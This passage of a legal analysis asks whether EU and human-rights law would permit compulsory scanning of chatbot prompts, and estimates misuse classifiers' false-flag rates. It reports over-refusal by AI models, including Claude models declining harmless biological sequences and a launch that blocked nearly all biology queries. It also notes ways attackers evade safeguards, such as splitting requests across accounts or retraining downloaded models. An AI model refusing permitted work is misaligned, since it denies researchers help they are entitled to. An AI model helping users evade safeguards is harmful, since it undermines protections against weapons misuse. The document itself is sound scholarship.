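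For a scanning law, this warning matters more than who "generates" an answer. A legislature can cause general monitoring without ordering it, by fining a provider for each dangerous answer. In *Poland*, the Court looked at what platforms had to do in practice to avoid liability, and it would presumably do the same here.

Whether a duty to control answers amounts to monitoring users therefore depends on the method. Training a model to refuse does not. The developer's staff can write test prompts, rate the model's answers and adjust the model until it declines the dangerous ones, all before the first customer logs in. Article 8 of the DSA concerns information that a provider transmits or stores for its users, and this work requires none of it. (Developers may also want to learn from real conversations, but a law could require the result without requiring that.)

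A filter that checks finished answers is a harder case. Many colour photocopiers will not copy banknotes. The machine checks every page, but few people would call this surveillance, because it sends no reports. A filter that only withholds answers works in much the same way, except that it runs on the provider's servers. But since an answer often reveals the question, a challenger could still plausibly call a compulsory filter on all answers general monitoring.

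The wording of a rule can determine which method it requires. A draft code of practice under the EU's AI Act asked developers to make best efforts to prevent "overfitting", here meaning that a model reproduces its training material too closely. De Cock (2025), a lobbyist for technology companies and non-profits, feared in *From Upload to Output Filters?* that this would mean a copyright filter on answers. But a developer can reduce overfitting during training, without looking at the answers customers receive. A legislature worried about weapons could similarly require providers to show in tests that their models rarely give dangerous help.

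There is evidence that chatbots have faults such a rule could correct. *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks* (Kaun, 2026) summarises tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group for which Kaun works. Eight of ten popular chatbots would help a teenager plan a violent attack. Most also failed to connect successive prompts that together clearly described a plan, though Anthropic's Claude did connect them. The products therefore differ in quality, and several of Kaun's remedies concern the product: risk assessments, yearly audits, and an end to suggested follow-up questions that lead a minor further into a harmful subject. Kaun also wants providers to cooperate with the authorities, but does not ask them to scan every prompt.

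Controlling a chatbot's answers avoids watching users, but it still restricts what they may read. Bassini (2025), in *Speech without a Speaker*, argues that a model's output can deserve constitutional protection even though no human is speaking, because the reasons for distrusting government control of speech apply whatever the source. A government that made refusals compulsory would have to justify them as a restriction on what people may read.

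Sometimes the danger is in the prompt alone. A man who describes a planned attack and then asks for train times can receive a harmless answer. The fact that the provider writes the answers doesn't justify reading prompts in such cases, so a government still needs another argument.

### A conversation with no audience

eBay's counterfeits reached buyers, and anyone on the internet could see the advertisement in *Russmedia*. A prompt usually reaches nobody but the provider. De Cock makes the same point about answers, which only the person who asked can see; if that person publishes one, the ordinary rules on publication apply from then on. Bassini leaves prompts out of the analysis altogether, because users have a "more limited ability to shape the public sphere".

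However, instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous even if only one person reads them. The same could be true of a conversation with a chatbot. Kaun cites a 16-year-old Finnish boy who stabbed three female classmates in May 2025 after an extensive conversation with ChatGPT, which he reportedly used to develop a manifesto and discuss his strategy.

Answers given privately can also be public when taken together. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Szpunar considers that a chatbot generally makes an article available to the public if users who ask about it systematically receive recognisable versions of its wording. In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri (2025) sees chatbots as the next step after search engines and social media, with a few companies again using algorithms to control what much of the world reads. These are good reasons to regulate answers,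 since one company supplies them to millions of people, but they don't apply to prompts, which users write individually.

Some chatbots can act as agents that send emails or run code for their users, so an instruction can affect strangers within seconds. But a legislature can require checks on the action itself, for example on a thousand identical emails before they are sent, and leave the rest of the conversation unscanned. It can do the same for features that publish what a model creates. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026), a study of abuse images under German law, finds that the liability of the people behind a model may depend partly on whether they included features for sharing the results.

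Many prompts come close to private thought because they have no audience. People tell chatbots things they would otherwise put in a diary or tell no one, such as a fantasy of revenge or doubts about their religion. De Cock objects that filters on answers would mean "policing private thought experiments". That seems too strong, since a user who is refused an answer can still think and write whatever they like. The objection applies much better to a duty to screen prompts and report the users who wrote them.

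Users type their prompts and send them to a company, so prompts are not literally thoughts, but they often express unfinished ones. People try out an idea and then drop it, and a scanner would record the idea without necessarily detecting that they dropped it. If providers scanned prompts, some people would stop writing such ideas down, including people who might have used the conversation to calm themselves. The lack of an audience therefore weakens the case for scanning prompts, but the example of the poisoner justifies withholding certain answers even from a single reader.

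### Lawful words and hidden purposes

SABAM at least had a catalogue of songs that Scarlet could search for, although copying a listed song was sometimes lawful. De Cock points out that a filter on a chatbot's answers has to block or allow the text before the user has done anything with it, when there is no way to tell whether the user will make a lawful parody or an unlawful copy.

This problem is worse for dangerous requests. Most are lawful to write, and whether they are dangerous depends on a purpose that the writer need not mention. Models are getting better at interpreting context, so limits like the one Feng relies on, from a 2023 survey in which models struggled to produce genuine parodies, may not last. But even a more capable model can't find a fact that is not in the text. If someone asks only how a toxin acts, the prompt doesn't show what they intend to do with the answer.

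A legislature could instead decide that purpose doesn't matter. Laws on explosives already keep certain chemicals from the general public, whatever the buyer's purpose, and a model could likewise withhold a nerve agent recipe from everyone. This reasoning works for a duty to restrict answers but not for a duty to report users. A report to the police implies that a particular person may be planning a crime, and purpose distinguishes a suspect from a chemistry student.

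There are exceptions, such as a request for a realistic sexual image of a child, which needs little inquiry into motive. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that under German law, the user who deliberately generates such an image is generally the main offender, and a developer or company head who acted with intent may be liable for assisting.

The design of some services also narrows the range of likely purposes. Feng discusses a Chinese case about a platform where users could train and share small add-on models for drawing a particular subject. One add-on reliably produced the comic character Ultraman. The court held the platform to a higher standard of care, even without a notice from the rights holder, because infringement had become so easy to foresee.

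A general-purpose chatbot is at the other extreme, since people use it for almost everything. Here the difference from *Scarlet* counts against the full scanning law, because the provider would have to infer a user's purpose from words that usually fit several purposes.

### One question from three people

Suppose three people send a chatbot the same question, asking which household cleaners give off a poisonous gas when mixed and how quickly the gas acts. One is a student preparing for an exam on laboratory safety, another is a novelist writing a murder scene, and the third wants to hurt a flatmate.

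Under a duty to scan prompts, the classifier receives three identical texts and must give them the same score. If the threshold is low, the provider blocks all three people and reports them to the police. If it is high, all three get through. Checking the rest of each conversation would help somewhat, but context exposes people who are honest or careless. The novelist, the most honest of the three, has probably explained that a character kills her husband, and the word "kills" raises the score. A careful attacker claims to work for a cleaning company, which lowers it.

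Under a duty on answers, the model can give everyone the same answer without treating anyone as a suspect. The answer lists the products that people should never mix, the symptoms of exposure and the advice to open a window. It leaves out quantities and ways of keeping the gas in a room. The student can pass the exam, the novelist has nearly enough for the chapter, and the attacker learns little more than what is already on the bottles' labels. The provider reports nobody. Someone like a factory safety officer loses most, because they have a legitimate need for the missing figures and must look them up elsewhere.

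The comparison changes if the attacker carelessly adds that the flatmate gets home at six, because the purpose is then clear from the prompt. A model trained to refuse will refuse, but the flatmate gets no warning. A scanner that picked out this message could lead to a call to the police in time, which is the best argument for searching prompts. A duty to report only what the provider already knows would cover some of these cases, those where the company's voluntary checks had found the message. The full scanning law would cover more of them, but it would also apply the same search to the student and the novelist.

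### Prompts that no provider sees

A careful attacker can also avoid the scanner. Everything a Scarlet customer downloaded at home passed through Scarlet's network, so a working filter there would have examined all of it. No AI provider sees this much of what its users do.

Many people reach a model through another business. A hospital might build an assistant for its nurses on a large AI company's model. The AI company then receives questions about lethal doses, perhaps without knowing that they come from a ward. The hospital knows its staff but probably has no classifier for weapons or planned violence. Feng observes that companies often filter the same model differently in different services, and would place the main duties on the business that chose how to use it, because that business can best foresee the risks. Feng would not require a company that supplies a model only to businesses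 to install output filters, even after a complaint.

This division makes sense for the copyright and reputation claims that Feng considers. It is less convincing for weapons, since a firm that sells a recipe app has no particular expertise in recognising nerve agents. A scanning law would therefore have to choose between the AI provider, which has that expertise, and the app firm, which knows the context, or require both to search the same prompts.

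An attacker can also split a project across several accounts or providers so that each prompt looks innocent. To detect this, providers would need to verify their users' identities and share conversations with one another. That would be a much larger system than the filter in *Scarlet*, which was limited to one company.

A scanning requirement is hardest to apply to downloaded models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, or parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run it at home. In Mojica-Hanke and colleagues' basic scenario, the user downloads the model and then makes the request. In their analysis, storage of requests and built-in sharing become relevant when someone offers the model as an app or an online service. With a plain download, no company receives the prompt, so the full scanning law would apply to nobody. Lawmakers could extend it only by requiring scanning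 software on people's own computers, which goes far beyond anything SABAM requested.

A government can fairly reply that a measure doesn't have to stop everyone. The Finnish boy used ChatGPT, and the Brazilian farmer whom OpenAI reported allegedly did too. Impulsive people use whatever is on their phone. And as long as hosted models are better than downloadable ones at a dangerous task, driving an attacker to a downloadable model has some value.

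This reply is strongest for violence that requires little preparation. It is weak for weapons and cyberattacks, because the people most likely to succeed at these are also the most able to install their own model. Under a universal duty, providers would then mostly scan the prompts of people who have no reason to hide, and a court assessing whether the law was necessary would have to consider this.

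Training a model to refuse is somewhat more durable, because the training stays with the model when someone downloads it, though a determined user can remove it with further training. A legislature can at least impose a duty to train models this way on an identifiable company while that company still controls the model. Feng would not require developers of open models to filter what strangers later do with them, and it's hard to see how they could. But they can still test a model and train it to refuse before they publish the weights.

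## Would the Charter forbid scanning if the ban did not apply?

Even where the ban protects an AI provider, a later EU regulation could require the company to scan prompts, and courts would apply the newer and more specific rule. The EU has already made such an exception to the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. A temporary regulation lets messaging services search users' messages for child abuse material. In July 2026, the Council extended it until 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council adopted Regulation extending the ePrivacy derogation for child sexual abuse detection* (2026). That regulation only permits scanning, but the EU could use the same kind of exception to require it.

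No regulation can set the Charter aside, and the Court has struck down an EU surveillance law for breaching it. The full scanning law would therefore have to satisfy the Charter whoever enacted it, and a national parliament would face a further obstacle.

### What a single member state could do

Under the E-Commerce Directive's country-of-origin principle, an online service generally has to follow only the law of the member state where it is based. The Court applied this principle strictly in *WebGroup*, which it decided together with *Coyote System* in June 2026. Two Czech companies that run pornographic websites had objected to two French rules meant to keep minors out. According to Baker McKenzie's *CJEU further shapes the country of origin principle*, one rule makes it a crime to let minors see pornography, and the other lets Arcom, the French media regulator, order a particular site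 to check its visitors' ages.

France could not apply the criminal provision to the Czech companies because the directive allows exceptions only for measures against "a given service", and a general law applies to every provider of a certain kind. Arcom's orders could qualify, because Arcom addresses each one to a named site. Sousa (2026), in *Grand Chamber clarifies age verification obligations, the country-of-origin principle and intermediary liability*, also reads the judgment as requiring individual decisions. According to the press release *Information society services* (2026) from the Court of Justice of the European Union, a state must also ask the provider's home state to act first, and notify that state and the Commission, except in urgent cases. Defenders of the French rules had argued that children's fundamental rights justified an unwritten exception for general laws. The Court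 refused to create one and considered those rights only when assessing proportionality.

France therefore could not impose the full scanning law on an AI provider based in Ireland, however serious the danger. It could empower a regulator to order that provider to scan if the service seriously endangered public security. Although the order would apply to only one company, it would cover all that company's users in France, so it would still have to comply with the Charter, and with the ban if that applied.

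The country-of-origin principle protects more companies than the ban does, because it covers online services in general and not only intermediaries. A small provider that stores no prompts could rely on it. However, it does not protect providers from their own home state, and it does not protect companies based outside the European Economic Area. Copyright is on the directive's list of excluded subjects, so a member state could apply a general copyright scanning law to foreign providers, but the principle would block a general law against weapons misuse, which is the more urgent aim.

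The Charter binds member states only when they apply EU law, but it would very likely apply to a national scanning law. This is because such a law would restrict services that EU law protects and make companies process personal data, which the GDPR governs.

### Keeping everyone's data

The Court has never ruled on a duty to scan prompts. Its closest decisions concern laws that made telephone and internet companies keep or analyse data about all their customers. These laws mostly covered traffic and location data, which show who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where, but not what they said.

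The Data Retention Directive of 2006 required companies to keep such data for between six months and two years, so that the police could use it against serious crime. An Irish campaign group and more than 11,000 people in Austria challenged the rules, and the Court declared the directive invalid in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). It accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the data would help, even though some criminals would use anonymous channels (paragraph 50). The directive failed because it went further than strictly necessary. It affected "practically the entire European population", including people with no connection to crime, and made no exception for those bound by professional secrecy. It also set no clear limits on access and did not require a court or independent body to approve access beforehand.

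In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), which concerned national retention laws, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the fight against serious crime, "however fundamental it may be", cannot justify keeping everyone's traffic and location data (paragraph 103). The ruling removed most of governments' hope that a law without the directive's many faults would survive. States may still order targeted retention if objective evidence links a group of people, or an area, to serious crime. The police may normally obtain only the data of suspects, after a court or independent body has approved the request. In terrorism cases they may sometimes obtain other people's data, if there is objective evidence that the data would help in a specific case.

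Applied to chatbots, this reasoning would allow an order to preserve the conversations of people whom evidence connects to a bomb plot, but not an order to preserve everyone's conversations in case someone turned out to be a plotter.

### Analysing everyone's data

The first *La Quadrature du Net* judgment (C-511/18, 2020) is a better guide to scanning, because a classifier does more than store information. French law allowed the authorities to make communications companies automatically analyse all their users' traffic and location data for patterns that might reveal a terrorist threat. The Court treated this as a serious interference with the rights of everyone whose data the software examined, including those it never flagged.

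It still allowed the analysis, on strict conditions. The state must face a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, and the measure may last only as long as strictly necessary. A court or independent body must be able to review the decision and stop the analysis. The criteria must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and a person must re-examine each positive result before the authorities act against anyone.

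The Court ranked national security above even serious crime. It used "national security" to mean preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country or directly threaten its population, such as terrorism. A legal assessment from the German Bundestag (2021) applies the ruling to automated scanning of communications and concludes that states may not use such scanning permanently to detect criminal offences, even the distribution of child abuse material.

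The Court added a condition about machine learning in 2022, in a case on the screening of airline passengers (C-817/19). The EU directive on passenger data requires "pre-determined" criteria. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* explains that the Court held this to rule out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process without human intervention or review. An AI provider could comply with such a rule by keeping its classifier unchanged between updates and having people approve each new version. But the Court was also concerned that people might be unable to challenge a match if nobody could explain how the system had reached it. This concern is harder to address, because a large classifier produces a score without reasons that a court could examine.

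### Why the Court relaxed its rules for copyright

The second *La Quadrature du Net and Others* case (2024) also came from France. Rights holders' organisations collected the IP addresses of people sharing files unlawfully, and a public authority then asked internet providers for the names behind those addresses. The Court allowed this, even though the aim was only to protect copyright.

It imposed several safeguards. Internet providers must store names, IP addresses, and traffic and location data in strictly separate systems, so that nobody can combine them into a profile of someone's private life. The authority may use the names only to identify suspects. Before it links a repeat infringer's name to the titles of the works they shared, a court or independent body must approve, and that review can't be entirely automated. An independent body must also check regularly that the system detects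 infringements reliably.

eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* describes the judgment as a partial departure from the strict approach to data retention. The Court changed its view mainly of how serious this kind of retention is. According to the Hellenic Copyright Organization's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-470/21*, it held that keeping everyone's IP addresses is not necessarily a serious interference, provided that companies keep the different kinds of data apart. A modest aim can therefore justify a mild interference.

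This does little to support the full scanning law, because prompts from a logged-in account already link a person's identity to their interests, which the Court wanted to keep apart. The safeguards, particularly the regular independent check on reliability, would be more useful to a legislature designing a narrower system. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to undergo such a check for its misuse classifiers.

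### Podchasov and the content of messages

The European Court of Human Rights has dealt with a law that did cover content. It is not an EU court, but the Charter must protect privacy at least as well as the European Convention on Human Rights, which that court enforces. *Case of Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) concerned a user of the messaging app Telegram. Russian law required such services to store the content of all messages for six months and the related traffic data for a year. The services also had to install equipment that gave the security services direct access, and to help decrypt encrypted messages.

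The human rights court found a violation of the right to private life. It was "struck by the extremely broad duty of retention", which covered everyone, suspected or not. The security services could access the stored messages without showing the company a court order, and decrypting some users' end-to-end encrypted chats would have weakened the encryption for all users.

Although Telegram is a private company, the court held Russia responsible for the storage because Russian law required it. By the same reasoning, a government that required AI providers to scan prompts would be responsible for the scanning.

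The decryption part applies less directly, since an AI provider's servers normally decrypt prompts anyway. It would matter if a provider built a service whose prompts it could not inspect, and a scanning law forced it to abandon that design.

*Podchasov* does not show that the Convention prohibits every large-scale search of content. In *Big Brother Watch* (2021), the same court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, including their content, if strong safeguards apply from the first authorisation to the final deletion. The British system it examined did not meet that standard. This case would still help a government more than the EU retention cases, but it concerned intelligence on foreign communications, which is quite different from a permanent search of what a country's own residents ask a chatbot.

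### The essence of the right

Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, a law that destroys the essence of a right is unlawful however good its purpose. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014, paragraph 39), the Court held that the Data Retention Directive left the essence of privacy intact because it did not permit anyone to learn the content of communications. In *Schrems* (2015), it held that a law compromises that essence if it gives public authorities "access on a generalised basis to the content of electronic communications".

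Prompt scanning reads content, so it seems to fall on the wrong side of this line. But under the full scanning law, the provider, which already has every prompt, would run the classifier, and the authorities would see only the prompts it reported. Whether that counts as generalised access depends on whether the Court would treat the provider as the state's agent. It might well do so, because the state would order the search, choose the categories and receive the results. On a similar point, the EU's data protection authorities said in 2022 that generalised access to messages to detect the grooming of children was "more likely to affect the essence" of the rights.

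The European Court of Human Rights applies a looser test than the one in *Schrems*. In *Podchasov*, it found that the law impaired the "very essence" of privacy insofar as it allowed generalised access *without sufficient safeguards*. A law with good safeguards might therefore pass the *Podchasov* test but fail the *Schrems* one.

The Court will probably avoid the question of essence if it can, because it could strike down the full scanning law for going further than necessary. The question would be harder to avoid if the law also made providers store every conversation and let the police search the archive, since that would be close to the Russian system.

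The line between content and traffic data is less sharp than this suggests. In *Tele2 Sverige*, the Court said traffic and location data can produce a profile "no less sensitive" than the content of communications (paragraph 99). Privacy advocates like to quote this passage, but a government could also use it to defend scanning. If analysing everyone's traffic data is about as intrusive as reading what they write, and the Court allows that analysis in an emergency, it is harder to say that analysing content can never be lawful.

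### Is a chat with a machine a confidential communication?

The retention cases applied the Charter together with the ePrivacy Directive. That directive prohibits anyone except the users from listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting communications without the users' consent. Member states can make exceptions only for a closed list of aims, such as national security and fighting crime. In *Tele2 Sverige*, the Court said that these exceptions must not become the rule.

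The directive fits chatbots poorly. It covers messaging services such as WhatsApp and Signal, which EU telecoms law defines by their direct, interactive exchange between "a finite number of persons". A conversation with a model has a person at only one end. The company could be counted as the other person, since it is a person in law, but it would then be a party to the conversation. Under a recital from a proposed successor to the directive, reproduced by EU Monitor, confidentiality means that only the parties learn of the communication. On this view, an AI provider that reads a prompt does not breach confidentiality, because the prompt was addressed to it.

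A one-to-one chat therefore probably falls outside the directive once the prompt has reached the provider's servers. Until then, the user's internet provider must keep the prompt confidential like any other traffic. The directive should also protect messages in a group chat that includes a chatbot, because the people in it are communicating with each other through the service.

The reforms of 2025 and 2026 have not settled the matter. Breyer's *ePrivacy Regulation* reports that the Commission planned to withdraw the proposed successor to the 2002 directive, which leaves the directive in place. The Commission then proposed a package of amendments to EU digital law, the Digital Omnibus. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, it does not reopen the rules on confidentiality and mainly changes those on access to people's devices. The Council of the European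 Union's *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) shows that the Council was still negotiating in May 2026. The extension adopted in July concerns services for communication between people, so it doesn't bring chatbots within the directive either. EDRi's *Europe's cookie law is really a law about surveillance* says that the directive's scope "has never matched the way people use digital services", and chatbots are a good example of that mismatch.

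Users without the directive's protection would still have the Charter's rights to private life and data protection, which apply whoever receives the information. The Court held in *Digital Rights Ireland* that an interference with privacy does not depend on whether the information is sensitive or the person has suffered any inconvenience. These users could also invoke the standards of the data retention cases, because the Court derived those standards largely from the Charter. But the Court would be freer to adapt them to a service whose provider is the intended reader of the prompts.

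### Testing the full scanning law

The test in Article 52(1) can be split into six questions. The table gives the probable answers for two laws that would make AI providers scan every prompt, one for copyright infringement and the other for attempts to build weapons capable of mass killing.

| Question | Copyright infringement | Mass-casualty weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Does a clear law provide for it? | Yes, if the legislature drafts it precisely | Yes, if the legislature drafts it precisely |
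| Does it respect the essence of the rights? | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Is the aim legitimate? | Yes | Yes, and it may be a matter of national security |
| Can it help to achieve the aim? | Probably | Probably |
| Is it strictly necessary? | No | Not as a permanent duty; perhaps as a temporary one |
| Is the balance fair? | No | Uncertain, even for a temporary duty |

**Legal basis.** The full scanning law would need more precise wording for either aim. Users cannot tell from the words "suspected misuse" which prompts will lead to a report. A legislature could name the protected works, or list particular pathogens and chemical agents and the steps needed to produce them. It would also have to decide who sets the classifier's threshold, since otherwise a company would determine the extent of the interference. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court required the legislation itself to contain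 clear rules on scope and minimum safeguards.

**Essence.** Nothing can justify destroying the essence of a right, so a law's aim makes no difference at this step. If the Court decided that compulsory scanning amounts to generalised access to content, both laws would fail, even though the second addresses the danger of a nerve gas attack.

**Aim.** Both aims are legitimate, but preventing mass killing can also count as protecting national security, the only aim for which the Court has allowed automated analysis of everyone's traffic data. A government would still have to show that the threat is genuine and present or foreseeable. Intelligence that a group is trying to culture anthrax would probably be enough. A general fear that models will make biological weapons easier to build might not be, although that fear becomes more concrete as models improve.

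**Suitability.** The Court applies the suitability test leniently. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, it was enough that the retained data gave investigators additional opportunities, even though criminals could avoid the system. By that standard, a weapons scanner would not fail merely because a skilled attacker can run a model at home. A copyright scanner would detect at least some users who upload pirated books or ask for whole chapters of them. A system that hardly ever found a real case could still fail, so its error rates matter.

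**Necessity.** The two results differ on necessity. A copyright scanner is unnecessary because milder measures would achieve most of the same protection. Developers can train a model not to reproduce books at length, and providers can run filters like those in *Poland* on the files that users publish, without reporting anyone to the police. Making the scanning temporary would not justify it either, since the Court has never accepted copyright as a reason for analysing everyone's communications.

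Milder measures such as refusals and answer filters exist for weapons too, but they would not alert the authorities to someone who already had most of the knowledge and revealed a plan while asking for a missing detail. A government could plausibly say that only a search of prompts would find this person. That argument justifies looking for some very specific signs while the threat lasts, but not a permanent search for every kind of misuse, so the full scanning law would fail as worded. The law would also exempt no one bound by professional secrecy, a fault the Court criticised in both *Digital Rights Ireland* and *Tele2 Sverige*.

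In *Scarlet*, the Court found that the provider's freedom to conduct business and its customers' rights outweighed copyright, and chatbot users have more to lose. The outcome is much less certain for weapons. Scanning might prevent thousands of deaths, even if the chance is small, but it would intrude on the privacy of everyone who uses the service, risk false reports, and probably deter students and researchers from asking legitimate questions about dangerous subjects. The Court has said that no aim is important enough to settle such a balance by itself, so the outcome would probably depend on the safeguards.

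### A weapons law that might survive

Suppose an intelligence service learns that a group is trying to produce a particular nerve agent, and has evidence that its unidentified members are using commercial chatbots. A statute allows a court to order the large AI providers to scan prompts for four months. The classifier looks only for production steps for that agent, as specified by government chemists. A trained person reviews each match before anything goes to the police. The providers immediately delete the classifier scores for all other users, an independent body tests the classifier every month, and anyone the police investigate eventually learns why.

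This order would satisfy nearly every condition from the first *La Quadrature du Net* case. The main doubt is that the Court set those conditions for traffic data, while the order also covers content. The strict limits on what the classifier looks for partly answer that doubt, as does the fact that no official reads the unmatched prompts. If an EU regulation lifted the ban, the order might survive review under the Charter.

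The same design would not work for copyright, even with identical safeguards, because copyright infringement does not threaten national security. It would also be difficult to use against ordinary violent crime. A man who plans to kill his wife is preparing one of the most serious crimes, but he does not threaten the security of the state, and the Court's cases would lead the police towards measures aimed at him in particular. The full scanning law would be harder to defend than a law about the nerve agent alone, because it treats his prompts and the nerve agent group's as one category, "misuse".

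Time limits would cause the most trouble in practice. The Court's exception is for threats that a state can describe and that may pass, and a government may renew a measure only while the threat continues. But a government worried about AI-assisted weapons is likely to think the danger will last as long as capable models are available. It would then keep asking for four-month renewals until the temporary order became the indefinite duty that the Court would not have allowed at the start. To prevent this, the reviewing court would have to demand new evidence for each renewal and be willing to refuse one even while the models were still improving.

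## How accurate and how costly would scanning be?

In *Scarlet*, the Court found that the filter might fail to distinguish lawful files from unlawful ones, and that it was complicated and costly. AI companies have since published figures that bear on both findings. Computing is now cheap enough that large providers could hardly complain about the cost of running a classifier. Accuracy is a harder problem, because misuse is so rare that most of the people flagged by even a very good classifier would be innocent.

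### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose users send an AI provider one billion prompts a day, and one in 100,000, or 10,000 in total, is misuse. A classifier that catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent prompts would produce 9,500 correct flags and about one million false ones. Fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

These inputs are illustrative. For other values, let *p* be the share of prompts that are misuse, *d* the share of misuse that the classifier catches, and *f* its false-positive rate, meaning the share of innocent prompts that it flags. Then:

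*share of flags that are right = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)*

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.00095%, roughly a hundredth of the assumed rate, for half the flags to be right. Catching more misuse would barely improve the flags' accuracy, because about 99% of them would still be wrong even if the classifier missed nothing. The rarity of misuse matters far more. If one prompt in 1,000 were misuse, nearly half the flags would be right. The true share of misuse is hard to establish because a provider can count only the misuse it detects.

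A government could object that the calculation treats each prompt separately. Someone planning an attack may send dozens of revealing prompts, so a provider could wait for several flags on one account before acting. Waiting would remove many random errors, but it would do little to protect a toxicologist, whose work sets off the classifier every day for the same reason.

### Published error rates

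The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which the company trains on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested an early version aimed at chemical weapons. In automated tests, the protected model refused more than 95% of attempts to extract forbidden information, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Refusals in ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power.

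The successor covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and works in two stages. First, a "probe" scores every conversation by taking a weighted sum, with learned weights, of the model's activations, the internal numbers it produces as it processes text. When the score is high, a separate language model examines the prompt and the answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, in which it did not affect the answers. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

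Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes that 0.05% as the rate of refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts all refused queries, including any real misuse. Under either definition, the rate limits the share of flags that can be correct. At a billion prompts a day, it would produce about 500,000 flags. If 10,000 of those prompts were misuse, about 2% of the flags would be correct even if the system caught every one.

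Each stage makes the next one easier by raising the proportion of misuse among the prompts that remain. Misuse is one in 100,000 of the original prompts, at best one in 5,500 of those the probe passes on, and at best one in 50 of those left after the second stage. A human reviewer would then read at least 49 innocent conversations for each dangerous one. Even this estimate is generous, because one in 100,000 was the assumed rate for misuse of every kind, and attempts to build weapons capable of mass killing are presumably much rarer. A law covering all misuse would require further classifiers for cyberattacks, child abuse and planned violence. If four classifiers each flagged a different 0.05% of prompts, they would produce two million flags a day.

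Free tools make many more mistakes. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared several of them on 105,000 samples. Meta's Llama Guard caught 97.4% of harmful prompts but also flagged 3% of benign ones. PromptGuard 2 caught 36.7% of harmful prompts and flagged 0.4% of benign ones. The table applies the published rates to the same billion prompts, though rates from a test set may not hold for real traffic.

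| Classifier | Misuse caught, out of 10,000 | False flags a day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative: 95% caught, 0.1% false positives | 9,500 | About 1 million | 0.9% |
| Anthropic's two-stage system: 0.05% of all prompts flagged | At most 10,000 | At least 490,000 | At most 2% |
| Llama Guard: 97.4% caught, 3% false positives | 9,740 | About 30 million | 0.03% |
| Break-even: 95% caught, 0.00095% false positives | 9,500 | 9,500 | 50% |

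### Known images are the exception

Scanning can be accurate even when its target is rare. Messaging services that search for child abuse material under the EU's temporary rules must report their results, and the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collects the figures for 2023 and 2024. In 2024 Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide and identified just over 26,000 as abuse material, or about one in 370,000. That rate is lower than the rate of misuse in the illustrative calculation, although it counts only the material Microsoft found.

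Nearly all flags on known images are correct. Google's hash-matching flagged 1,834 items in 2024, and human reviewers rejected ten of them, or 0.54%. For PhotoDNA, a widely used matching tool, the Commission cites an estimate of no more than one false positive in 50 billion. At a billion files a day, that would be at most one false match about every 50 days.

The error rate rises when software has to interpret content. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, scans for new abuse material and for grooming. Its moderators took no action on 13% of flagged cases in 2024, down from 20% the year before. That is far below the 98% or more in the table. But adults who approach children are probably much more common on such an app than weapon builders are among chatbot users, so a prompt scanner would likely have a higher error rate.

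Official documents can confuse precision with the false-positive rate. According to the Commission, a classifier made by Thorn, a child protection organisation, can be set to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Precision is the share of flags that are right, and the two figures can both hold only where at least 9% of the files are abuse material. If the material is as rare as Microsoft found it to be, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 370 false flags for each correct one. A legislature that relied on the 99% figure when writing a scanning law could therefore greatly underestimate the number of false flags.

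The other companies' figures are less informative. Meta's rate of 0.12% counts only the items and accounts that it restored after an appeal, so it leaves out everyone who did not complain. Microsoft had too little data to calculate a rate. The Commission concluded that the available data were "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether the scanning is proportionate, but that nothing indicated it was disproportionate. In his *Chat control evaluation report*, the digital rights campaigner Patrick Breyer objects to making the temporary rules permanent on such evidence and criticises "significant error rates". His first objection is sound, since missing data cannot show that a measure is proportionate. His criticism of the error rates is overstated for known images, where Google's reviewers confirmed more than 99% of flags.

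### Who would be flagged by mistake?

If a system wrongly flagged 0.05% of prompts and these errors were spread evenly, a person who sent 20 prompts a day would trigger three or four false flags a year. In practice, most people would probably never trigger one, while people in some professions would trigger them constantly.

*BioFirewall* (2026) tested how often three Claude models declined to engage with biological sequences, some toxic and some harmless. Sonnet 5 declined 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 declined nearly as many toxins, 76.4%, but only 6.6% of the harmless sequences. Haiku 4.5 declined none of the sequences. The models themselves refused, without a separate classifier, but the gap between Sonnet and Opus suggests how much a provider's technical choices could affect researchers' daily work.

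Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had a similar effect on a much larger scale. Anthropic reported that the model's safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but biologists triggered them far more often. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that an outside tester, Vals AI, found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions, and that evaluators on another test, Agents' Last Exam, saw about 35% of tasks refused. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut the biology diversions by about 85%, which mostly helped people with everyday questions, such as those about their lab results. Questions on virology and toxicology still go to the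 weaker model.

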